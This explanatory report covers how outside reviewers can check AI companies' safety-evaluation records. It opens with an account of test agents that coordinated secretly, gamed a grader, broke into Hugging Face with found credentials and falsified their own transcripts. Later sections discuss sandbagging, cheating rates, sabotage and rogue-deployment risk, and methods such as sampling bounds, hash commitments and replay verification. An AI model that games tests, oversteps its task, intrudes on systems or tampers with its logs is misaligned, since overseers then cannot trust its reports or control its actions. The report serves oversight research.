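In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

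The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimated that the specified weakness could not work for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages. On July 8, some of them began leaving messages there in the names of folders they created. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually joined in.

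Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would inspect their transcripts, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it.

The attack grew out of that effort. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and the next day it discovered that a malicious dataset could make the company's servers expose private files. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours.

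Records of the break-in alone could have shown what the agents took, but the chains of thought also gave evidence of why they took it. Most of the agents seemed to want information about how the test was scored, rather than the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help other agents. The researchers also searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

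Much of this came from matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. Doing that properly required a nearly complete set of records. "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others, but until their third visit the researchers thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

The researchers also found that some of the transcripts were partly false. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript record one command while a different one ran. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". They found this tampering in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases they saw were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

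#### What the researchers could not examine

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI had deactivated the model and barred its own researchers from using it, so the investigators could not question it or rerun the test with one detail changed to see whether it still attacked. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves.

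OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI says agents had used similar message boards since May and kept compromising its systems after July 13. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had earlier called for independent investigations to cover all three, and The Decoder reports that METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months. The transcripts were therefore good evidence of what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but not of what made the model behave that way.

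#### An AI model did much of the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. It searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check. The same model powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack.

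Wijk and colleagues openly report the model's mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and, in another case, made up differences between two sets of transcripts. When they asked it to find who wrote 15 messages about the attack, it found three writers, while OpenAI's more careful search of the same transcripts found six. Its search for tampering missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

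GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to judge the agents leniently. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second instance review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

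This objection is more serious for some findings than for others. The researchers estimated when each action took place, and their estimates agreed well with the true times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. Anyone can also read the quoted messages and judge what they mean. The agents' motives are less certain, because the researchers mostly read passages that GPT-5.6 Sol had picked out. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to excuse the agents, so its evidence of wrongdoing is more convincing than its failure to find more. It may also have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

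Running part of the analysis on another company's model would have been a useful check. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several models and looking closely at the cases where their results differ, partly because AI graders are biased towards models like themselves. But Wijk and colleagues are probably right that they could not have done the work in six days without AI.

### How far can a reader trust the chain of thought?

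Much of the evidence about models' motives comes from what they write before they act, which may not reflect what drives them. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it leaves out or misstates the real reasons for an answer. *CoT may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness* (METR, 2025) suggests that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. For example, a model might plan a shortcut in detail and then misleadingly call it a "simplification", but a reader can still see the shortcut.

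The Hugging Face agents were surprisingly open in writing about cheating and forging their records, and a search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to disguise its reasoning. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest that this openness may come from OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on their chains of thought. If a company punished a model for writing about cheating, the model might learn to cheat without writing about it.

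METR similarly found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to hide it. METR already had some reason for concern, because OpenAI had reported an incident in which a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

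Even a visible chain of thought can be hard to interpret. OpenAI studied "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or train it. By the end of one stage of training, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI's researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Wijk and colleagues also marked parts of the reasoning they quoted as unclear. Apollo's figures for GPT-5.5 are limited too, because they include only awareness of being tested that the model put into words. The 0 percent in the comparison samples means that no sample showed more than slight signs of this awareness, so the model may still have recognised a test without saying so.

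Reviewers can identify reward hacking from a transcript more confidently than sandbagging. A reward hack usually leaves traces in the commands the model ran and the files it changed, so reviewers can often confirm it without relying on the model's reasoning. Sandbagging may leave no trace, because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

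## How can outsiders tell whether the records are representative, complete and true?

Even a careful evaluator sees only what the company hands over. The company could pick its best-looking runs, leave out a test that went badly, or pass on an edited transcript. Some of this can happen innocently, for example if staff routinely delete the logs of runs that crash. An evaluator who reads only a sample may also get an unrepresentative one by chance, even if the company is honest.

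### How many transcripts are enough?

Suppose an evaluator reads n transcripts, picked at random, and finds no reward hacking in any of them. If the model hacks in a share p of its runs, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this bound, more than 95 percent of such samples would contain at least one case. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular bad reaction. The bound is close to 3/n once n reaches about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of 3" as a standard tool in drug safety and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

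| Transcripts read, all clean | Upper bound if the reader catches every case | Upper bound if the reader catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The EU's code of practice asks companies to include at least five transcripts for each evaluation. Even if all five are clean, the model could still misbehave in almost half its runs. Three hundred clean transcripts are enough to show that a behaviour is uncommon. An evaluator needs about 30,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would still mean 100 cases a day for a model that does a million tasks a day.

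The right-hand column applies to readers who miss some cases. A reader who catches only half the cases observes half the true rate, so the bound doubles. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) assumes that people catch 80 percent of violations and AI scanners 50 percent. On those assumptions, ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes about 75 clean transcripts if people read them and 120 if a scanner does, compared with 59 for a perfect reader. These catch rates are cautious guesses, and if the real rates are lower, the bound is too low. Some behaviours, which may include sandbagging, leave no trace in a transcript. Their catch rate is close to zero, so no number of clean transcripts helps to rule them out.

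A check that misses most bad responses can still work if auditors can run it many times. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *IMMACULATE* in which a provider cheats on 10 percent of its customers' requests and a check recognises only 1 percent of the bad responses. An auditor who tests about 3,000 responses has a 95 percent chance of catching the provider.

This formula, like the one for confidence intervals, assumes independent runs, but repeated attempts at one task are not independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that developers who reported results at or near zero were counting different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. A "0%" given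 without the underlying counts is even harder to use, because 4 cases in 1,000 also round to 0%.

Most importantly, every transcript must have had the same chance of being selected. If a company has 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a reward hack, and hands over 300 of the 900 clean ones, the evaluator will find no reward hacks and calculate an upper bound of 1 percent on their rate, when the true rate is 10 percent.

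### Random and targeted samples

A random sample is good for estimating how common a behaviour is but bad for finding rare cases. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 transcripts show a model trying to get out of its test environment, and that 15 of those 20 are among the 200 longest runs. An evaluator who reads 200 random transcripts has only a 33 percent chance of seeing any of the 20, while one who reads the 200 longest sees 15.

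That targeted search doesn't estimate the overall rate, though. It found 15 cases in 200 runs, or 7.5 percent, while the true rate is 0.2 percent. If the longest runs had all been clean, the evaluator would have learned nothing about the other 9,800. It makes sense to do both and keep the counts separate. Company staff often know best where to look, so an evaluator should ask them for suggestions but shouldn't let them make the whole list.

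A company can also skew its records by double-checking only the results it dislikes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met that threshold. When METR asked for details, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the statement was inaccurate. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even so, an employee who had wrongly given a reassuring answer was much less likely to get a chance to correct it. The same bias would arise if a company reread only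 its alarming transcripts to see whether it could reclassify them.

### What the company leaves out

Even a random sample covers only the records the evaluator can draw from. A company may have tested several versions of a model and reported only one, stopped a test that was going badly, or left out results from a harness that made the model more capable.

Unreported attempts can make a weak result look solid. In the earlier example, a score of 40 on 100 tasks was just low enough to put the whole confidence interval below a threshold of 50 percent. A model that passes half of such tasks on average has a less than 3 percent chance of scoring 40 or lower. If the company runs ten independent tests and publishes only the lowest score, that chance rises to 25 percent, but the published confidence interval is the same as if the company had run one test.

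McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that some companies have done something similar with ordinary benchmarks, where the aim is a high score, by testing multiple variants of a model to overfit specific benchmarks. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculates whether such hidden selection could account for the margins on public leaderboards. The method can show that a lead is small enough for selection to explain, but not whether any company actually selected among variants. An outsider could similarly calculate how many hidden attempts would be enough to produce a safety score, but would have to ask the company how many it made.

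In their template for reporting evaluations, Reuel and colleagues ask whether the company ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. They also ask when it ran the tests, who received the results at each stage, and what legal or strategic constraints kept results from publication.

### The assurance checklist

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a more systematic way to question companies, an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for the first time during the evaluation of GPT-5. METR can test the model it receives and read its chain of thought, but its conclusions also depend on facts that only the company knows. For example, if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do badly on tests of AI research, a low score on those tests would not have shown that the model lacked the ability. METR reported that OpenAI's answers made it more confident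 that its measurements were not misleading.

METR published the full list of assumptions it put to Anthropic later that year, when it reviewed the company's report on sabotage risk. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. The main assumptions were that:

- nobody had trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability;
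- METR knew about any surprising feature that would make the model more capable, such as a scratchpad shared by many instances;
- METR's access was good enough to draw out performance comparable to the best the company had seen;
- the model did not do large amounts of hidden computation between the tokens it wrote;
- METR could read the raw chain of thought, and training had not directly penalised it for containing reasoning about scheming, deception or reward hacking;
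- nobody had seen the model or its earlier snapshots sandbag, and the company had run monitoring that should have detected it;
- the company knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

These questions cover much of what a company could leave out. The question about METR's access, for example, is meant to detect whether the company withheld better-elicited versions of its model. A company that never looked for sandbagging could truthfully say it had seen none, so METR also asks it to confirm that it looked.

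METR tried to test Anthropic's answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. These employees could not simply repeat the official version, so a conflict between their accounts and Anthropic's would point to a lie or a mistake. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR also asked whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the risk report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic said it had received none relating to sabotage risk.

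METR had interviewed only one employee when it published its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but a single interview is thin evidence. If one in five of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false, one interview would have a 20 percent chance of reaching one of them, and ten interviews would have an 89 percent chance. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that METR picks people at random and that they speak freely. The prospect of interviews may do more good than the interviews themselves, since a company is less likely to lie if its staff might contradict it.

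The checklist still relies on Anthropic's own statements, so it can miss an honest mistake. When METR asked for more detail, one of Anthropic's first answers proved too reassuring. METR also could not directly verify the company's estimates of the effective compute used to train its models. The public has to take even more on trust, because METR could not publish the answers.

Companies have continued to answer such questions. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it updated answers on key claims from a later questionnaire. But METR warned that evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to check whether later models had learned to hide misbehaviour.

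*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. In January 2026, it placed the best current practice at the lowest level. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. However, researchers have built or proposed several checks that replace some of the auditor's trust with evidence.

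### Running the tests again

The simplest of these checks is for the evaluator to repeat some of the company's runs. The company provides a complete list with the model version, harness and settings for each run. The evaluator then picks some at random, repeats them and compares the results. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking that a provider fine-tuned a model as promised, gives the odds for this kind of spot check. If k of N results are false and the evaluator repeats s of them, the chance of picking at least one false result is:

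1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Here C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from N. If 20 of 200 results are false and the evaluator repeats 10 at random, the chance that at least one of those 10 is false is 66 percent. If only one of the 200 is false, the chance falls to 5 percent.

In practice, a second run rarely matches the first word for word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that always select the most likely next token, and got 80 different outputs. The outputs vary because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which changes with how busy the servers are. In a long agent run, one different word near the start can lead the model to take different actions later.

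The evaluator therefore has to compare pass rates instead of transcripts, which takes more runs. Suppose a company reports a 40 percent pass rate and the evaluator repeats 30 of the tasks. Chance could move the evaluator's score by about 18 percentage points in either direction. A repeat of that size would expose a made-up score that was far from the true rate, but not a score inflated by five points.

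Repeating a test is a good way to counter selective reporting of lucky scores. If a company published only the lowest of ten scores, an evaluator who repeats the test in full will probably get a result closer to the truth. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access for this reason, meaning that evaluators can keep using the same model after the company has updated it. Repeating the test also shows whether the company's procedure produces the claimed results, but not whether the original transcripts are genuine or whether the company disclosed every test.

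*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes two checks on a declared training run. A verifier can repeat parts of the work to check that the declared procedure gives the declared results, but must also establish that nobody could feasibly have produced such a declaration without doing the work. Some forgeries leave discrepancies at only a few points in a long record, which a random check will probably miss.

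If the company will not let evaluators run its model, a neutral data centre might be able to check its claims instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The data centre would report only whether a claim, such as an evaluation result, was correct. Both sides would have to believe that it leaks nothing, which could require new hardware or very strict security.

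### Fixing the records before the draw

A company can prove that it did not swap or edit transcripts after learning which ones the evaluator wanted. The method relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the string changes completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. The procedure has five steps:

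1. The company calculates a hash for every transcript, mixing in a secret random number (a "salt") so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash.
2. It signs and publishes the list of hashes. The list fixes the number of transcripts and their exact contents but reveals none of the text.
3. The evaluator draws a random sample from the list.
4. The company hands over those transcripts and their salts.
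5. The evaluator recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. A transcript that the company can't produce counts as a failure.

The company has to publish the list before the evaluator draws the sample. Otherwise, the company could edit the chosen transcripts to look better before publishing the list.

This is enough for an evaluator who trusts their own draw, but the public may wonder whether the evaluator and the company agreed on the sample beforehand. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol, NoCherry, in which neither of them chooses the sample. The company registers its list with several independent servers. A public network releases an unpredictable number every three seconds, and one released a few seconds after the company signs its list determines the sample. Anyone can later check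 that the company revealed the right items.

Calculating the sample from the list itself would be simpler, but the company could then keep changing the list until it got a sample it liked. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) demonstrates this problem using a record of a model's calculations. An attacker can fake one part, check whether the sample would expose it and, if so, make a small change that produces a new sample. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

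An outside source of randomness doesn't fully solve this, because a company could register several lists and show only the one with the luckiest draw. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad, a 10 percent sample misses all of them 35 percent of the time. If the company secretly makes five attempts, the chance that at least one sample misses them all rises to 88 percent. NoCherry therefore makes the company register its list under a name the parties agree on in advance, and an honest server refuses a second list under that name. The company also can't abandon an unlucky draw by claiming that a server failed, because the evaluator checks directly with the servers what the company registered.

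These steps take little computing time or storage. On a laptop, salting and committing 100,000 items took a fifth of a second, and the list takes up about 67 bytes per item. Hashing the files takes longer, about 25 seconds for 10 gigabytes. The current version has not run in production. The tests used local servers, so delays across a real network could cause more failed registrations.

The method protects records only after the company commits to them, so a company that edits its transcripts before hashing them will still pass. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that sampling the committed items can't show that the company left nothing out. A matching hash also doesn't show that a transcript was genuine in the first place, and *ReplayAudit* includes the same warning about training records.

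Companies could narrow both gaps by committing earlier. The harness could hash each transcript automatically as the run ends, leaving little time to edit it. The company could also register its planned runs before starting them, so that outsiders could see if it abandoned a test. Reuel and colleagues mention a version of this in which a company publishes the hash of a confidential test plan and can later prove what the plan contained.

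### Did this model write this text?

An evaluator with a copy of the model can check whether the model produced a given transcript. A language model scores every possible next token, then picks one with the help of random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the verifier runs the same model with the same seed over the recorded text and checks which token the model would have picked at each position. A small difference at one position can't throw off the rest of the check, as it could in a repeated run, because the verifier always continues from the recorded text.

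When the provider was honest, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed the model to save money (AUC above 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). Detecting subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider does no extra work, and the verifier makes a single pass through the text, which usually takes less computation than generating it. Cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation would give stronger guarantees but are still far too slow for long transcripts.

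To run this check, outside evaluators need the model's weights, which most leading companies keep secret. The company would have to let them run it on its own systems, and its logs would have to include the seeds. The experiments tested wrong settings and software bugs, not forged transcripts. A forgery should be easier to spot when a person has written long passages, since few of the words would match the model's choices. A single altered sentence might go undetected, because the method is most reliable over large batches of text.

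This check could also miss some false transcripts. In the Hugging Face incident, agents made some transcripts record one command while a different one ran. Such a transcript could pass, because the model may well have written every word attributed to it.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed a faster version that compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the compressed model. It proves less about transcripts, however, because a match shows only that the model processed the text. Someone could write the text by hand, run it through the real model and record genuine snapshots.

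Other methods check whether a company is serving the model it says it is. In Guo and colleagues' method, the company commits to a model and then proves that a random sample of its responses is close enough to what that model would produce. Their prototype slowed the service by about 1 percent. The method relies on the company being unable to tell an auditor's requests from a customer's.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to check a model's identity without its weights or the company's help. The test sends the model many short questions and compares the pattern of its one-token answers with a fingerprint recorded earlier. With all 40 questions, it wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of impostors. A cheaper version sends 16 questions 15 times each, costs at most a few cents, and has an error rate of 9.5 percent. That error rate is too high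 to support an accusation, but the test is cheap enough to run every day as an alarm. An evaluator could use it to check for signs that a company had released a different model from the one the evaluator tested, although it may not distinguish a late snapshot from the final version.

### Runs that nobody recorded

All of these checks need a record to examine. If a company deletes every trace of a test that gave an alarming result, the hashes of the remaining records will still match, repeated runs will still agree with them, and the checks will still confirm that the model wrote the remaining transcripts. To rule out such a deletion, someone would have to account for everything the company's computers did.

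*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how the operator of a computing cluster can prove that it ran no undeclared work. Proposed solutions include chips that monitor memory traffic, tamper-proof enclosures, and equipment that commits to all the data entering and leaving the cluster. Many of these ideas were designed for treaties between governments that don't trust one another. These measures would be a heavy burden for a company that only wants to show it reported all its safety tests. An evaluation can also use so much less computing power than training that it would be easy to hide among other work.

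An embedded evaluator could make a rougher check by comparing the company's list of tests with the records of the system that assigns jobs to its computers. This would probably reveal a test that was left out by mistake, but not one that was carefully hidden. The evaluator would be most likely to learn about a hidden test from an employee who remembers it, and METR's single interview had little chance of finding such an employee.

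## What happened when companies opened their records to reviewers?

Most of the public evidence on what such reviews achieve comes from METR. Since the summer of 2025, METR has read non-public records at OpenAI and Anthropic several times and published accounts of what it saw and criticised, and what the companies changed. The companies corrected several errors. METR never rejected the main conclusion of a risk report it reviewed, but more than once it agreed for reasons other than the company's.

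### The gpt-oss experiments

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss for anyone to download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to test whether a malicious user could bring it to the danger level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" capability.

METR reviewed the method OpenAI used to assess gpt-oss for biological, chemical and cyber risks. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the retraining data and tasks, and test transcripts. METR and the other outside reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The transcripts came from a trial run of the method on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Because METR reviewed a trial run, OpenAI could still change the main experiment, but METR had to read the published paper to follow up on the gpt-oss results.

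OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Their suggestions had to improve the elicitation or add tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI did not seek an independent repeat of the experiment because few outsiders could carry one out. That is a fair reason, but it meant that only OpenAI ran the experiment before the release. Outsiders with the skills could try it afterwards, but by then OpenAI could not withdraw the model.

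METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several were about ProtocolQA, a biology test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier o3 model, which was close to the "High" threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A claim that a new model stayed below "High" could therefore depend heavily on this test, and METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models.

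At METR's suggestion, OpenAI also strengthened the retraining by adding practice material that resembled ProtocolQA, which it made by having o3 insert mistakes into biology protocols. Without such practice, a low score might have meant only that the simulated attacker had trained the model on the wrong things. OpenAI also published refusal data that helped distinguish refusals from a lack of ability. METR had asked for data on how scores on both biology and cyber tests rose with more computing power, and OpenAI provided this for one test.

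OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight as implemented, probably because it treats one of the urgent ones as only partly addressed. OpenAI followed five of the seven suggestions on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests.

OpenAI partly addressed METR's recommendation to state clearly what would make a model "High". It replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that covers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore examine how OpenAI measured the danger, but not how much danger would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. As a compromise, METR suggests that companies show their current thresholds to the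 public or to outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using. Anthropic argued that the models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Part of the argument was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.

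METR received the unredacted report, sample data from alignment tests, and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also saw the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early version of the model.

The most important correction came from a follow-up question. In its answers to METR's assurance checklist, Anthropic had indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave unwelcome thoughts out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

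This weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. The company had reasoned that a model with deceptive motives would almost certainly have shown some sign of them, since it would need written reasoning to work out how to hide them. METR replied that the model might hide them naturally, or might have learned to do so in training, especially if training had penalised such reasoning. No evaluation transcript could have settled the matter, because a chain of thought with nothing alarming in it looks the same whether the model had nothing to hide or had learned not to write it down.

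An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim without changing the overall conclusion. The drop is only a rough guide to how much Anthropic fixed, because METR also raised new issues during the review. One of the three remaining significant issues was the possibility of hidden motives. METR also thought that evaluation awareness could have distorted the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed, and that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage.

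METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. Anthropic likewise writes that both METR and the internal team endorsed its assessment of the risk but questioned some of the argument and evidence.

METR relied on a single employee interview and had to accept some of Anthropic's evidence without verification. This included the estimates of effective compute that Anthropic used to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR also considered testing Anthropic's misbehaviour monitors on MALT, METR's collection of agent runs. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in MALT did not match those the monitors were meant to detect. METR relied instead on Anthropic's own evidence of the monitors' accuracy.

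### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided five passages that it withheld from the public version and another draft review by its internal team, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent its criticisms on February 25, Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR reviewed that version too.

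The revisions reduced METR's list from 8 significant and 15 minor issues to 6 significant and 9 minor ones. METR had originally objected that Anthropic looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, although such goals could also come from other stages. The other significant issue it removed was that Anthropic had not clearly stated what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

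A shorter list of objections doesn't necessarily mean stronger evidence, because a company can remove an objection by running a new experiment, wording a claim more carefully or deleting the claim. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the February version, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

In private messages, Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than Anthropic reported. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking had failed on 4 percent of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of the unscanned tasks and found nothing more worrying there than in the rest, so METR downgraded its objection to a minor issue.

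On another point, METR accepted Anthropic's statement instead of the transcript analysis it had suggested. Anthropic had tested the model on tasks that were impossible without cheating, and METR pointed out that the transcripts could show whether the model wrote about its decision to cheat. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR dropped the issue. The answer may well be right, but METR could have asked for a sample of the transcripts to check it.

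METR's own tests produced evidence that was not in Anthropic's report. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR had not checked the two models in the same way, so the comparison is rough. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of runs. METR thought that a model with these known faults could have others that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. It was also concerned that the model could recognise many of those tests as artificial. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

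METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that kind of evidence before a release, so the same records would have given METR less assurance when Anthropic decided to release the model.

#### The staff survey

METR's second review of Opus 4.6, published in May 2026, covered the risk that the model could automate research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. In March, METR knew from the public system card that five of them had changed their answers after a follow-up, and it objected that Anthropic had overstated the result. METR did not learn that an answer was missing until the later review, when Anthropic shared details of the follow-ups.

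Anthropic also shared the survey questions, which had a bigger problem. Even the most reassuring answer available couldn't support a claim that the risk was very low. That answer was that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the survey defined "unlikely" as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

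The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" the next level of Anthropic's safety policy. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's experience running controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

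METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. The company had tried to rule out full automation of research, but AI could greatly speed up progress without it. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose only the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR removed one significant and one minor issue from an updated review because Anthropic was expected to correct its description of the missing answer. The correction could not fix the survey's flaws, which would have required better questions and more people.

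METR saw the follow-up conversations only in summary. It also did not investigate in depth Anthropic's assumption that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology. Neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then.

### The Frontier Risk Report

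In the Frontier Risk Report, also from May 2026, METR made its own case about risk instead of criticising a company's. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including details of their own use of these models. Some companies also privately reported incidents of misbehaviour. METR combined this information with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and public evidence.

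The report was about "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR considers this a firmer statement about risk than it could make in previous projects, because it had deeper access and studied more kinds of evidence.

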